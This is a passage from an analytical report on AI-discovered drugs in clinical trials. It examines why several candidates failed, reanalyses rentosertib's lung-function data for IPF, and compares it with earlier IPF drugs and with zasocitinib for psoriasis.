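The trial of VRG50635 came closer to settling that question. Verge Genomics developed the drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The company first tested it in 80 healthy volunteers, who tolerated it well, according to Clinical Trials Arena. It then tested the drug in 50 patients, with no placebo group. According to *Top Line Results of the Phase 1b... Proof of Concept Study*, doctors watched the patients for eight weeks without treatment, then raised the daily dose from 400 to 600 to 800 mg in eight-week steps for those who could tolerate it.

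At week 32, spinal fluid from 11 patients contained more of the drug than is needed to block 90% of PIKfyve's activity. Blood tests also showed the expected effects on the enzyme's pathway. Yet the patients' ability to move, speak and breathe declined about as fast as it had before treatment.

Blood levels of neurofilament light, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve fibres, rose quickly and stayed high, although a drug that protects nerves should lower them. A second protein, from the cells that support nerves, followed the same pattern. The disease alone is unlikely to explain this. In an earlier abstract, Cadavid had reported that neurofilament was stable over the eight weeks before treatment, with a median of 72 picograms per millilitre at the start and 74 at the end.

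Cadavid and colleagues, many of whom worked for Verge, think the drug made cells release more of both proteins without damaging the cells. The unchanged rate of decline fits that explanation, but a trial with no placebo group can't confirm it. If they are right, the marker stopped measuring nerve damage once patients took the drug. A drug that made cells retain neurofilament would have the opposite effect, lowering the marker and looking effective even if it protected no nerves.

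Of the six failures, this one gives the best reason to doubt the target, because the drug reached the nervous system in the intended amount and patients got no better. But about a third of them stopped before reaching the 600 mg dose, eight had serious treatment-related side effects, and a trial of 50 people could have missed a modest benefit. It's also possible that blocking PIKfyve helps only before symptoms begin, which the trial didn't test.

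### A hopeful scan result that faded

Recursion found REC-994, a drug candidate for cerebral cavernous malformation, by looking at pictures of cells. The disease causes clusters of abnormal, leaky blood vessels in the brain. In human cells, researchers switched off a gene linked to the disease, then used software to search for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. This method can find a drug without anyone first choosing a target.

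Sixty-two patients took 200 mg, 400 mg or a placebo for a year. The first results, in September 2024, suggested that the drug was safe but showed no improvement in what patients or their doctors reported, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*. But scans showed that lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% on the placebo. Recursion (2025) called the scan and disability results promising when it presented them in February 2025.

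With roughly 20 patients in each group, a drug with no effect would produce a gap that large in its favour about one time in seven. Recursion had also examined two doses, a disability scale and a subgroup with brainstem lesions, so it had several chances to find something encouraging.

In the trial's extension, patients took 400 mg, including those who had been taking 200 mg or the placebo. In May 2025, Recursion announced that the trends had not lasted in any of these groups and that it was stopping. *Recursion's REC-994* (2025), a page by the patient group Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, carries the company's statement, which singles out the patients who had switched from the placebo as the most important.

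Those patients provided a second test of the 400 mg dose. If the effect was real but wore off after a year, it should have appeared in them, because they had only just started the drug. Global Genes reported that their scans and functional outcomes showed no promising trends and that the results looked like the natural course of the disease. The comparison is imperfect because the extension had no placebo group. But luck is the simplest explanation for the first-year difference, and the extension probably kept Recursion from running a larger trial based on that difference.

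Money may also have affected the timing. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* that Recursion shelved three drugs that month as it cut costs after merging with Exscientia, although a spokesperson called the decision "data-driven".

The results don't show why the drug failed. Too little of it may have reached the lesions, the reactive oxygen it neutralises may not drive the disease, or the cells in the original experiment may have been a poor model of vessels in a living brain. Because the search started from the appearance of cells, the researchers also had no single protein to check.

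### Two drugs stopped with little explanation

Exscientia promoted DSP-1181 as the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. In a joint announcement published by the University of Dundee, Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo, said that the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. The law firm CMS, in *World First as AI-designed Drug Starts Clinical Trials*, added that the search had required about 350 compounds, compared with a typical 2,500.

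The reason the drug failed is much harder to find than the figures of 350 compounds and 12 months. Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma (2021) still listed it in its pipeline in July 2021, but the company disclosed the following January that it had dropped the drug. Endpoints News reported only that the drug had failed to meet the study's criteria, which might have concerned side effects, blood levels or something else.

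The reason for stopping SGR-2921 is clear, but the underlying cause isn't. Schrödinger's *Investigational CDC7 inhibitor* described the company's design platform as physics-based, so the drug only loosely counts as AI-designed. *SGR-2921, a potent CDC7 inhibitor* (Izadi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that in mice carrying human leukaemia, the drug engaged its target more strongly as the dose rose and was active against the cancer. Schrödinger then began a Phase 1 trial planned for about 50 patients, most of whom had few treatments left.

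In August 2025, Schrödinger announced that SGR-2921 had contributed to two patients' deaths. Ryan (2025), in *Clinical Development Is Discontinued for SGR-2921*, reports the investigators' judgement but not the causes of death or the doses. The molecule may have damaged something other than its target, CDC7, or blocking CDC7 may itself be dangerous, since healthy cells also have to copy their DNA.

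Oncology Pipeline counted two other CDC7 drugs still in active development. Patients in those trials may face the same danger if it comes from the target, but probably don't if it comes from Schrödinger's molecule. Companies have to report unexpected serious reactions to the FDA, but the agency generally keeps those reports confidential while a drug is experimental.

### How far a failure points to its cause

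A failed Phase 2 trial can mean that the target was wrong, that the molecule was inadequate, or that the drug had a real benefit the trial missed, and these explanations aren't equally likely.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a chosen target matters 40% of the time, and that a useful drug has an 80% chance of passing Phase 2 and a useless one a 5% chance. The table gives the probability of each explanation for a failure, depending on how often molecules block their targets well enough.

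| Explanation | 80% of molecules are good enough | 50% of molecules are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| The target doesn't matter | 80% | 71% |
| The target matters but the molecule falls short | 11% | 24% |
| The drug works but the trial missed it | 9% | 5% |

If the researchers then confirm that the molecule blocked its target well enough, the probability that the target is wrong rises to 88% in both columns. The measurement raises the probability more when molecules are unreliable. If AI makes molecules better, a failed trial will be stronger evidence that the target is wrong, even without the measurement.

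The remaining 12% is the chance that the trial missed a drug that works. A larger trial can reduce that chance, but measuring the target can't. The calculation also assumes that researchers know how much blocking is enough, and they may not. The first trial of EXS-21546 showed clear and lasting effects on the receptor, but the company later decided that the drug needed to do more.

Even a firm conclusion about a target doesn't explain why the AI system chose it. Verge could remove PIKfyve from its list after the ALS trial, but it still wouldn't know whether the choice came from an error in analysing one dataset or from a general tendency of the platform to pick the wrong proteins, and only the general tendency would threaten its other programmes.

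### Which errors an earlier check could have caught

BEN-2293 is the best candidate for an earlier check. The biopsies in the published summary came from the second part of the trial, at the same stage as the outcome measurements. BenevolentAI could have taken some in the first part, when 32 people used the ointment or a placebo for one or two weeks, and measured whether the ointment made the Trk receptors less active. If it didn't, the company could have changed the dose before recruiting another 91 patients. If the receptors were less active but the skin was just as inflamed, that would have been an early warning about the target, though a weak one from so few people.

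Older evidence was also available. Fierce Biotech notes that another company, Creabilis, had run a Phase 2 eczema trial of a drug against one of the three Trk receptors more than a decade earlier.

An early check stopped EXS-21546 and spared up to 104 further patients a treatment that probably wouldn't have helped them. Exscientia might have asked how much the drug had to block its target before designing it, but some of the evidence came from a competitor's later trial. Stopping could also have been a mistake, because modelling can wrongly predict that a drug will fail, and nobody will find out unless someone restarts the trial.

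Probably no earlier mechanistic check would have caught the problem with VRG50635. The drug passed the obvious check by reaching the spinal fluid at the planned concentration. Only a trial in people with ALS could show that this didn't slow the disease. REC-994 also had to be tested in patients, and even a year of scans gave a misleading result.

SGR-2921 had engaged its target in animals, and the usual safety studies had not prevented the trial from starting. Phase 1 exposed only a small number of people to the drug, but two of them died. Results from other companies might have helped. Fierce Biotech's *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths* notes that companies had worked on CDC7 for more than 20 years without getting a drug into late-stage trials. Nobody outside Sumitomo and Exscientia can say what would have detected the problem with DSP-1181.

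An earlier mechanistic check might therefore have helped in two of the six cases, where the question was whether the drug blocked its target enough. The doubts about the theory of the disease arose from results in patients. We would expect this pattern if laboratory work is good at testing molecules and poor at testing targets, but six cases are too few to establish this.

### Baricitinib and the value of a known drug

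BenevolentAI got a much faster answer about baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In February 2020, its researchers searched a large computerised map of biomedical findings for approved drugs that might keep the new coronavirus out of lung cells, and proposed baricitinib. An American trial called ACTT-2 began giving it to hospital patients in May. By December, researchers had published results from 1,033 people, all of whom received the antiviral remdesivir. Those who also took baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for those who didn't.

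The larger RECOVERY trial in Britain later tested the drug in 8,156 patients. Of those who received it, 12% died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received usual care alone. A trial needs nearly 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Baricitinib's trial produced results faster than BEN-2293's, even though both had a 28-day outcome. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A First-in-Human... Proof of Concept Study* (2023), the BEN-2293 trial took from October 2020 to January 2023 to recruit and follow 123 people. Its researchers had to start with low doses on small areas of skin because nobody had used the drug before. Doctors already knew baricitinib's dose and main side effects from arthritis patients, and the pandemic had filled hospitals with people who could join a trial. An AI system that proposes new uses for old drugs can get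 results much sooner than one that designs new molecules, at least for common diseases that run their course quickly.

The trials established that baricitinib helps, but not that BenevolentAI's reasoning was right. The first proposal relied on the drug's ability to block a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Baricitinib also calms the immune system, which is why doctors use it for arthritis. Other drugs that do this also reduced deaths from severe Covid-19. Most of the benefit probably came from this second effect, which the researchers also discussed that February. If so, the system picked a good drug for a reason that was at best incomplete, but the pick would still count as a full success if judged only by its outcome.

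### What companies disclose about failures

When a design process is opaque, outside researchers can still study the molecule it produced, but only if the structure is public. CAS, which catalogues chemical structures, wanted to assess how novel DSP-1181 and EXS-21546 were, but found that their exact structures had not been disclosed and looked for clues in patent filings. An outside laboratory that wanted to repeat Exscientia's measurements would have had to start with the same search.

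Outsiders may not be able to tell what the AI did. In April 2023, Fierce Biotech reported that BenevolentAI's platform had identified Trk receptors as a cause of itch and inflammation in eczema, and treated the failure of the company's eczema drug as a blow to the platform. Six months later, BenevolentAI told Endpoints News that the drug hadn't used its target-identification approach. Both accounts could be partly true if another part of the platform was involved. To decide whether the failure counts against the target-identification model, outsiders have almost no evidence except the company's own description.

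The stated reason for stopping a trial can also vary with the audience. Hopkins told Endpoints News that ending the EXS-21546 trial "wasn't a clinical data decision" but a strategic one. The trial registry, as Larvol quotes it, gives "emerging data" on the therapeutic index as the reason. A Verge vice president said that VRG50635 had failed a planned efficacy analysis, according to Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate in return to AI drug discovery*. The registry entry reads "lack of risk-benefit data", which wouldn't tell most readers that the drug had failed the analysis. The neurofilament results appeared in a conference abstract, and overviews such as Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) mention only that the drug didn't get past an early trial.

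Companies have understandable reasons for saying little. Exscientia hoped to find a partner for its A2A programme, so it had no interest in publishing a detailed case against its own molecule. Market rules require listed companies to disclose news that could move their share price, and BenevolentAI issued its eczema results under such a rule. Investors need to know promptly that a drug has failed, but they have less use for biopsy data that might explain why. The company also may not survive long enough to publish that data. BenevolentAI left the stock exchange in March 2025 and then merged with another firm, according to Rogelberg.

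Recursion was more open about REC-994. It gave the trial's data and samples to the patient group, which plans to study who responded and why, according to Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *REC-994 Assets Transferred*. There may be no true responders, since lesions also shrank in more than a quarter of the placebo group, but researchers outside the company will be able to check.

Published forecasts would be just as useful as trial data. Exscientia has published a comparison of EXS-21546 levels in volunteers' blood with its models' predictions, and the predictions were good. But none of the companies seems to have published a forecast, made before the trial, of how likely its drug was to help patients. Without one, even a fully reported failure can't show whether the system overestimated the drug's chances or gave it a low chance from the start.

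## Randomised trials of the leading candidates, and how earlier lung drugs fared

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether a target chosen by AI works in patients. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. AI picked the protein that the drug blocks and designed the molecule. Published results are available from one randomised trial. Another candidate, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, is much closer to approval, but it acts on a protein that biologists already understood well.

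### How the software arrived at TNIK

Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, produces the kind of ranked list described earlier. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) explain in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they fed it gene-activity data from patients' lungs, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. They limited the search to enzymes called kinases that a small molecule could block and that were new to the field. TNIK ranked first among five finalists, but the software may have ranked other proteins higher without those limits.

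The novelty filter makes the choice riskier because it excludes proteins that other companies have already tried in the disease, and those are the most likely to have evidence from patients.

The team tested the software by training it on data from before a cut-off date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. Success on that test shows that the software can anticipate the industry's interest, but not that the targets work, since companies take up many that fail.

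After the ranking, the researchers examined the scores and found that TNIK was linked to several processes known to drive scarring. They also found that the TNIK gene was more active in some cell types in scarred lungs than in the same cell types in healthy lungs. The drug then reduced scarring in mice and rats. This is reasonable support for the target, but drugs against other IPF targets with similar support have failed in patients.

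Even if rentosertib works, blocking TNIK may not be the whole reason. In laboratory tests, the drug blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase, but at higher concentrations it also blocked several others that help regulate scarring, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals that cause cells to make scar tissue. As with baricitinib, the software may have picked a good drug for an incomplete reason.

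### Seventy-one patients for twelve weeks

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, which ran at 22 Chinese hospitals from June 2023 to August 2024. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo. About half were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the standard drugs at the time.

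The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event of any kind during treatment. Adverse events occurred in 43 of the 54 patients on rentosertib (80%) and 12 of the 17 on placebo (71%), a gap too small to mean much in a trial of this size. Serious reactions to the treatment were rare, but with only 54 people on the drug, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect one patient in 18.

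Most of the side effects that made patients stop treatment were liver problems or diarrhoea. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, reports that each affected 14.8% of patients, which would be eight of the 54, and that both cleared up once patients stopped the drug.

These withdrawals also affect the evidence of benefit. The drug's side effects would probably cause more people to leave the rentosertib groups than the placebo group. If so, the groups that researchers compared at week 12 were no longer quite the randomised ones. Insilico ran a second analysis that estimated the missing measurements from those of similar patients. That works if the people who left were doing about as well as the patients they resembled, but not if they left because they were getting worse.

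### The difference between drug and placebo

Attention focused on a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL (95% interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

What matters is how much better patients did on the drug than on the placebo, and an approximate answer follows from those figures. The width of each interval implies a standard error of about 45 mL for the drug group and 49 mL for the placebo group. The standard error of the difference is then

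√(45² + 49²) ≈ 66 mL

so the drug's advantage was about 119 mL, with a 95% interval from −11 to 248 mL. This is only an approximation from the published intervals, and an analysis that adjusted for each patient's condition at the start might give a narrower one. Taken at face value, a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time.

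The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three dose groups. If none of the doses had any effect, the best group would still beat the placebo group by about 38 mL on average, by chance.

Insilico describes the benefit as dose-dependent, which would be a reason to believe in it, but patients who took 30 mg twice a day did less well than those who took the same daily total as a single 60 mg dose. The higher peak drug level in the blood from the single dose may matter, or the difference between the two groups may be noise.

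Later articles have overstated the result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review of AI in drug design, describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, although it is the change within one group. *ERS Congress 2025*, a report from a conference of lung specialists, says treated patients gained 188 mL, which seems to be the figure for a subgroup and is nearly double the gain in the whole 60 mg group.

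The other measurements are mixed. PUMCH's summary reports improved cough symptoms and a two-point improvement in quality of life at the top dose. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the researchers saw an improvement in coughing but called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive".

Blood tests gave some support to the proposed mechanism. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the trial, reports that a protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, fell most in the 60 mg group, and that patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. An anti-inflammatory protein rose. An effective drug should cause these changes, but they don't show that blocking TNIK caused them. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers used a commercial blood test, one version of which covers about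 3,000 proteins. With that many, around 150 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### How much one patient can matter

Measured changes in lung capacity over 12 weeks are noisy. In the 60 mg group, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 190 mL. With that much variation, about 40% of patients losing lung capacity at the usual rate would appear to have gained some.

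A more recent trial shows how easily this can mislead. In November 2026, Rein Therapeutics announced early results for LTI-03, an inhaled IPF drug, from 24 patients, before revealing which of them had received the drug and which placebo. McCrear (2026), in *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF*, reports that eight of the 24 had gained lung capacity at 12 weeks. Judging from the rentosertib data, at least a third of patients would be expected to improve even if the drug had no effect.

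In a group of 17 patients, one odd reading can shift the average a lot, and this may have happened in the rentosertib trial. Insilico published a version of the lung results that left out one placebo patient and one patient on the lowest dose. Each patient's lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so their true starting point was uncertain.

*A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, an unsigned web page from Rentosertib Tracker, gives the placebo group's change as −62.3 mL instead of −20.3 mL. The two figures are consistent if 16 of the placebo patients averaged −62.3 mL and the remaining patient gained about 650 mL. A starting measurement that was 600 mL too low would produce a gain of about that size, so the −62.3 mL figure probably excludes that patient.

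Without that patient, the drug's advantage would be 161 mL. Even with the same margin of error, the interval would run from about 31 to 290 mL, which excludes zero. One person's breathing test on one day may therefore determine whether the lung result is statistically significant. Excluding someone for a doubtful baseline is fair, provided the researchers set the rule before they knew which treatment each patient had received.

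### What the result looks like after shrinkage

Past IPF trials help to set the prior for the shrinkage formula in the section on selection. According to *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, patients on placebo in the two Phase 3 trials of nintedanib lost 207 and 240 mL of lung capacity a year, and nintedanib reduced that loss by 94 and 125 mL. If the loss is steady, after 12 weeks patients on a drug that stopped the disease completely would have about 50 mL more lung capacity than patients on placebo, and patients on nintedanib would have about 25 mL more.

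The 119 mL in the rentosertib trial is more than twice what stopping the disease completely would produce. That figure can be accurate only if the drug restores lost lung capacity, which no approved treatment does.

A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 mL gives a new drug about a one-in-six chance of at least halting the disease, which is generous given the record of earlier lung drugs. With this prior, the best estimate of rentosertib's advantage at 12 weeks falls from 119 mL to about 43 mL, though other priors give quite different estimates.

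| Prior for the true effect at 12 weeks | Best estimate | Chance that the drug helps at all |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 25 mL | 15 mL | 74% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 50 mL | 43 mL | 86% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 100 mL | 83 mL | 93% |
| Centred on 25 mL, standard deviation 25 mL | 37 mL | 94% |

The last row assumes that new IPF drugs typically work about as well as nintedanib, which is hard to defend when so many have failed. Leaving out the doubtful placebo patient raises the estimate in the second row from 43 to at least 58 mL.

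Under all four priors, rentosertib is more likely than not to do some good, though that includes benefits too small for a patient to notice or a trial to detect. None of the priors supports a benefit as large as the 119 mL measured in the trial. The calculation also leaves out the withdrawals, and it covers only 12 weeks of a disease that lasts for years.

### Earlier lung drugs with promising Phase 2 results

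Several other IPF drugs looked good in Phase 2 and have since gone through a larger trial. The table gives each drug's advantage over placebo in lung capacity. It includes the best-known cases of the past decade but isn't a complete list.

| Drug | Phase 2 trial | Advantage in Phase 2 | Later trial | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | 95 mL | ISABELA 1 and 2: 1,306 patients | 23 and 3 mL a year at the higher dose; stopped early |
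| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | 178 mL | ZEPHYRUS-1: 356 patients | 70 mL, interval −60 to 190 |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 patients, 28 weeks | 2.3 percentage points of predicted capacity | STARSCAPE: 664 patients | 21 mL worse than placebo; stopped early |
| Bexotegrast | About 120 patients, 12 weeks | About 140 mL at the top dose | BEACON-IPF: about 360 patients | Stopped early over safety |
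| Nerandomilast | 147 patients, 12 weeks | 62 mL with standard drugs, 88 mL without | FIBRONEER-IPF: 1,177 patients | 69 mL after a year at the top dose; approved |
| Admilparant | 255 patients, 26 weeks | Slower decline | ALOFT-IPF: about 1,255 patients | 60 mg succeeded; 120 mg missed significance |

Two of the six succeeded. Nintedanib, an older drug, also went from a good Phase 2 trial to success in Phase 3. But a good Phase 2 result in IPF has not reliably predicted success in Phase 3, and rentosertib's trial was smaller than all of these except ziritaxestat's.

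Ziritaxestat is the closest match to rentosertib. It also had a small 12-week trial in which patients on the drug gained lung capacity while those on placebo lost it, and the 95 mL difference was not far from rentosertib's. Over a year in 1,306 patients, the difference almost disappeared.

Pamrevlumab's advantage in Phase 3 was 70 mL, about 40% of its Phase 2 advantage. The 50 mL prior happens to shrink rentosertib's advantage to a similar fraction, 36%. Pamrevlumab's 70 mL was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but nerandomilast won approval with an advantage of about the same size in a trial more than three times as large. Pamrevlumab may have been modestly useful, and its Phase 3 trial too small to show it.

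The investigators who ran the Phase 3 trial of zinpentraxin alfa re-examined the Phase 2 data to find out what had gone wrong, and found that two placebo patients with extreme losses of lung capacity had produced the apparent benefit. In the rentosertib trial, the odd placebo reading seems to have made the drug look worse instead. In trials this small, one or two patients can change the result. Roche had dropped zinpentraxin alfa for IPF by the time rentosertib entered Phase 2, but was still developing it for a bone marrow disease, according to GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II*.

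Bexotegrast shows that improvements in blood markers and scans don't guarantee that a drug helps patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of how lungs scar, describes a Phase 2 trial in which 12 weeks of treatment lowered the amount of collagen visible on lung scans by 20%, which is more direct evidence of reduced scarring than a protein in the blood. The next trial, which the European register ctis.eu lists as lasting 52 weeks, ended early because patients on the drug were having more serious trouble with their disease than those on placebo. A 12-week trial would probably have been too short and too small to reveal this.

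Nerandomilast is the most encouraging precedent for rentosertib, since its Phase 2 trial also lasted 12 weeks. But its advantage was about the same after a year as after 12 weeks, so there is no reason to expect an early advantage to multiply. The drug also didn't reduce the combined rate of flare-ups, hospital admissions and deaths in the main trial, though fewer patients died on the higher dose. Lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint, and even the approved drugs have a stronger record on it than on survival.

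MIMS's *Admilparant shows promise in idiopathic, progressive pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) describes a 26-week Phase 2 trial of admilparant that was several times larger than rentosertib's. The newest result came in October 2026, when Bristol Myers Squibb announced that 60 mg twice a day had met its goal for lung capacity after 52 weeks, while 120 mg had slowed the decline but missed statistical significance. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, notes that the company released no effect sizes. Because a larger dose can do worse than a smaller one even with hundreds of patients in each group, the tidy dose response among rentosertib's groups of 18 is weak evidence.

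Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 IPF trials in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* and concluded that drugs aimed at a single biological pathway have had limited success, partly because other pathways can take over. This applies to rentosertib too, though blocking more than one kinase might help it. The review includes a second rentosertib trial, planned for 60 adults in the United States. The reviewers left out trials with published results, so this trial had presumably reported none by their last search in March 2026.

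### Ten years from target to answer

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Carol Satler, who runs the programme, described the trial as randomised and double-blind. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, Proffitt (2026) calls the design "surprisingly traditional" for a company so invested in automation.

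| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico picks TNIK |
| About mid-2021 | It chooses the molecule, roughly 18 months later |
| About 2022 | Tests in healthy volunteers begin |
| June 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a trial |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |
| September 2026 | First patient in Phase 3 |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins, according to the company's plan |
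| October to December 2029 | Main results: the registry estimates October, the company December |
| September 2030 | Earliest approval the company expects |

It will take about ten years to go from choosing the target to learning whether it matters in patients. AI sped up the first 18 months. Even if it had done that work overnight, the answer would not come until 2028. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". About 25 months passed between the end of the Phase 2a trial and the start of Phase 3, which was longer than the whole design stage.

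Meanwhile, Insilico has kept using the platform to design drugs. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) said that it had nominated 31 preclinical candidates, 13 of which had clearance for human trials. Not all of them share rentosertib's risk, because many act on better-known targets. But Zhavoronkov thinks TNIK could matter in more than 60 diseases, and the company already has several other molecules aimed at it. If TNIK turns out to be the wrong target, much of the work on those molecules will have been done before anyone knew.

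The Phase 3 trial may also be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose that half the patients take the placebo and that changes over a year vary as much as they did in nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial. A trial of 320 people then has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 86 mL. The chance of success is about 61% if rentosertib is as good as nerandomilast, and at least 85% if it is as good as nintedanib was in its trials. A clear success would be strong evidence that the drug works, because a useless drug would rarely produce one, but a failure wouldn't show whether the target was wrong or the benefit was modest.

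Proffitt reports that Insilico will measure proteins in the Phase 3 patients to study how the drug works and what other diseases it might treat. These measurements could also make a failure easier to interpret. The company has a tool, inClinico, that predicts trial results, so it could publish the kind of advance forecast that the six failed drugs lacked.

Rentosertib will also face more competition by then. Nerandomilast is now approved, and admilparant may follow. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* adds that nintedanib and pirfenidone are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper, which will make them hard to displace. A drug could beat placebo in 2029 and still offer little beyond what patients already take.

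### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib treats plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that relays signals between immune cells. By the time zasocitinib reached Phase 3, there was little doubt that blocking TYK2 helps, because the FDA had approved Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which acts on the same protein, in September 2022. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, had by then worked on TYK2 for a decade, according to BioPharma Dive. Two months after the approval, Nimbus announced a successful Phase 2 trial, and Takeda then bought the drug.

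Nimbus wanted a molecule that was more selective for TYK2, which closely resembles three related proteins. Drugs that block those proteins can cause serious side effects. Nimbus's software assessed more than 13,000 compounds, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One of the scientists involved told Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* that, in their modelling, a normal dose of zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2's activity over a day, compared with 24% for deucravacitinib.

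Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials that compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that one trial had 1,108 people, and that the two trials met all their main goals and all 44 secondary ones. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that 52% to 61% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% on the standard severity score.

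With a difference that large, a trial would need only about ten patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 250 per group to detect nerandomilast's benefit in IPF. Psoriasis changes visibly within weeks and responds strongly to treatment, while IPF progresses slowly and the measurement is noisy. The gap in trial size therefore reflects the diseases, not how well AI designed either drug. Outcome checks will expose a bad design model much sooner in some diseases than in others, and a company that uses one model for both skin and lung drugs could learn how well its skin drugs work while still not knowing about its lung drugs.

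Takeda also compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's selectivity and to how long it blocks the immune signal that TYK2 carries. She led the trial, so she knows the data well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

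The comparison is unusually informative about design because both drugs act on the same protein in the same disease, so a bad target can't explain why one did better. The difference in dose might explain part of the gap, but being able to give more of a drug safely is one of the benefits of designing it to be selective.

pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027. If the agency approves zasocitinib, many headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. Nimbus's head of research has already declined that label for a compound that dates from 2020. Approval would be good evidence that computational design can improve a molecule, whatever people call the software. It would say almost nothing about whether AI can choose targets, because biologists had already chosen this one.

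The same will be true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. AIAIAI.FYI lists two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due between late 2028 and early 2029. GB-0895 blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets, so the rentosertib trial will probably be the first Phase 3 test of a target that AI found. The rentosertib results are due several months after those for GB-0895.

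## Portfolio studies of early checks on mechanism

The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib won't have results until late 2029, but a company can learn a lot about a drug long before its main trial ends. In the first few dozen people who take it, researchers can measure whether it reaches the right tissue and acts on its target. Genetic studies can sometimes show whether the target matters in the disease before anyone takes the drug. Several groups have reviewed large numbers of past drug programmes to see how well such evidence predicted their results.

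### The four links between a dose and a benefit

Four things must happen for a drug to help patients in the way its designers intended. Enough of it must reach the diseased tissue and stay there, it must bind to its target, the binding must change the biology that the target controls, and that change must affect the disease.

| Link | How researchers measure it in people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
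| Exposure | Blood samples, spinal fluid, biopsies | Levels in blood may not match levels in the tissue |
| Binding | PET scans with a radioactive tracer that attaches to the same protein | Someone has to develop a tracer for each target |
| Activity | A chemical, electrical or behavioural response that the target controls | Nobody may know how large a response is enough |
| Relevance to the disease | Human genetics beforehand, otherwise the trial itself | Most targets have no genetic evidence |

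Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, describes such checks for drugs meant to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia. Researchers can't measure a drug directly in a living brain, so they sample spinal fluid. If the drug diffuses freely into the brain, they can instead measure how much of it in the blood is not attached to proteins. A PET scan shows whether the drug binds to its target. If the tracer's signal from the target falls by 80% after a dose, the drug occupies about 80% of the target. To test for activity, researchers give patients the drug or a placebo for 10 to 14 days, then record their brain waves or test their memory. Zhu, who works for the drug company Astellas, advises researchers to decide beforehand how large a change would count.

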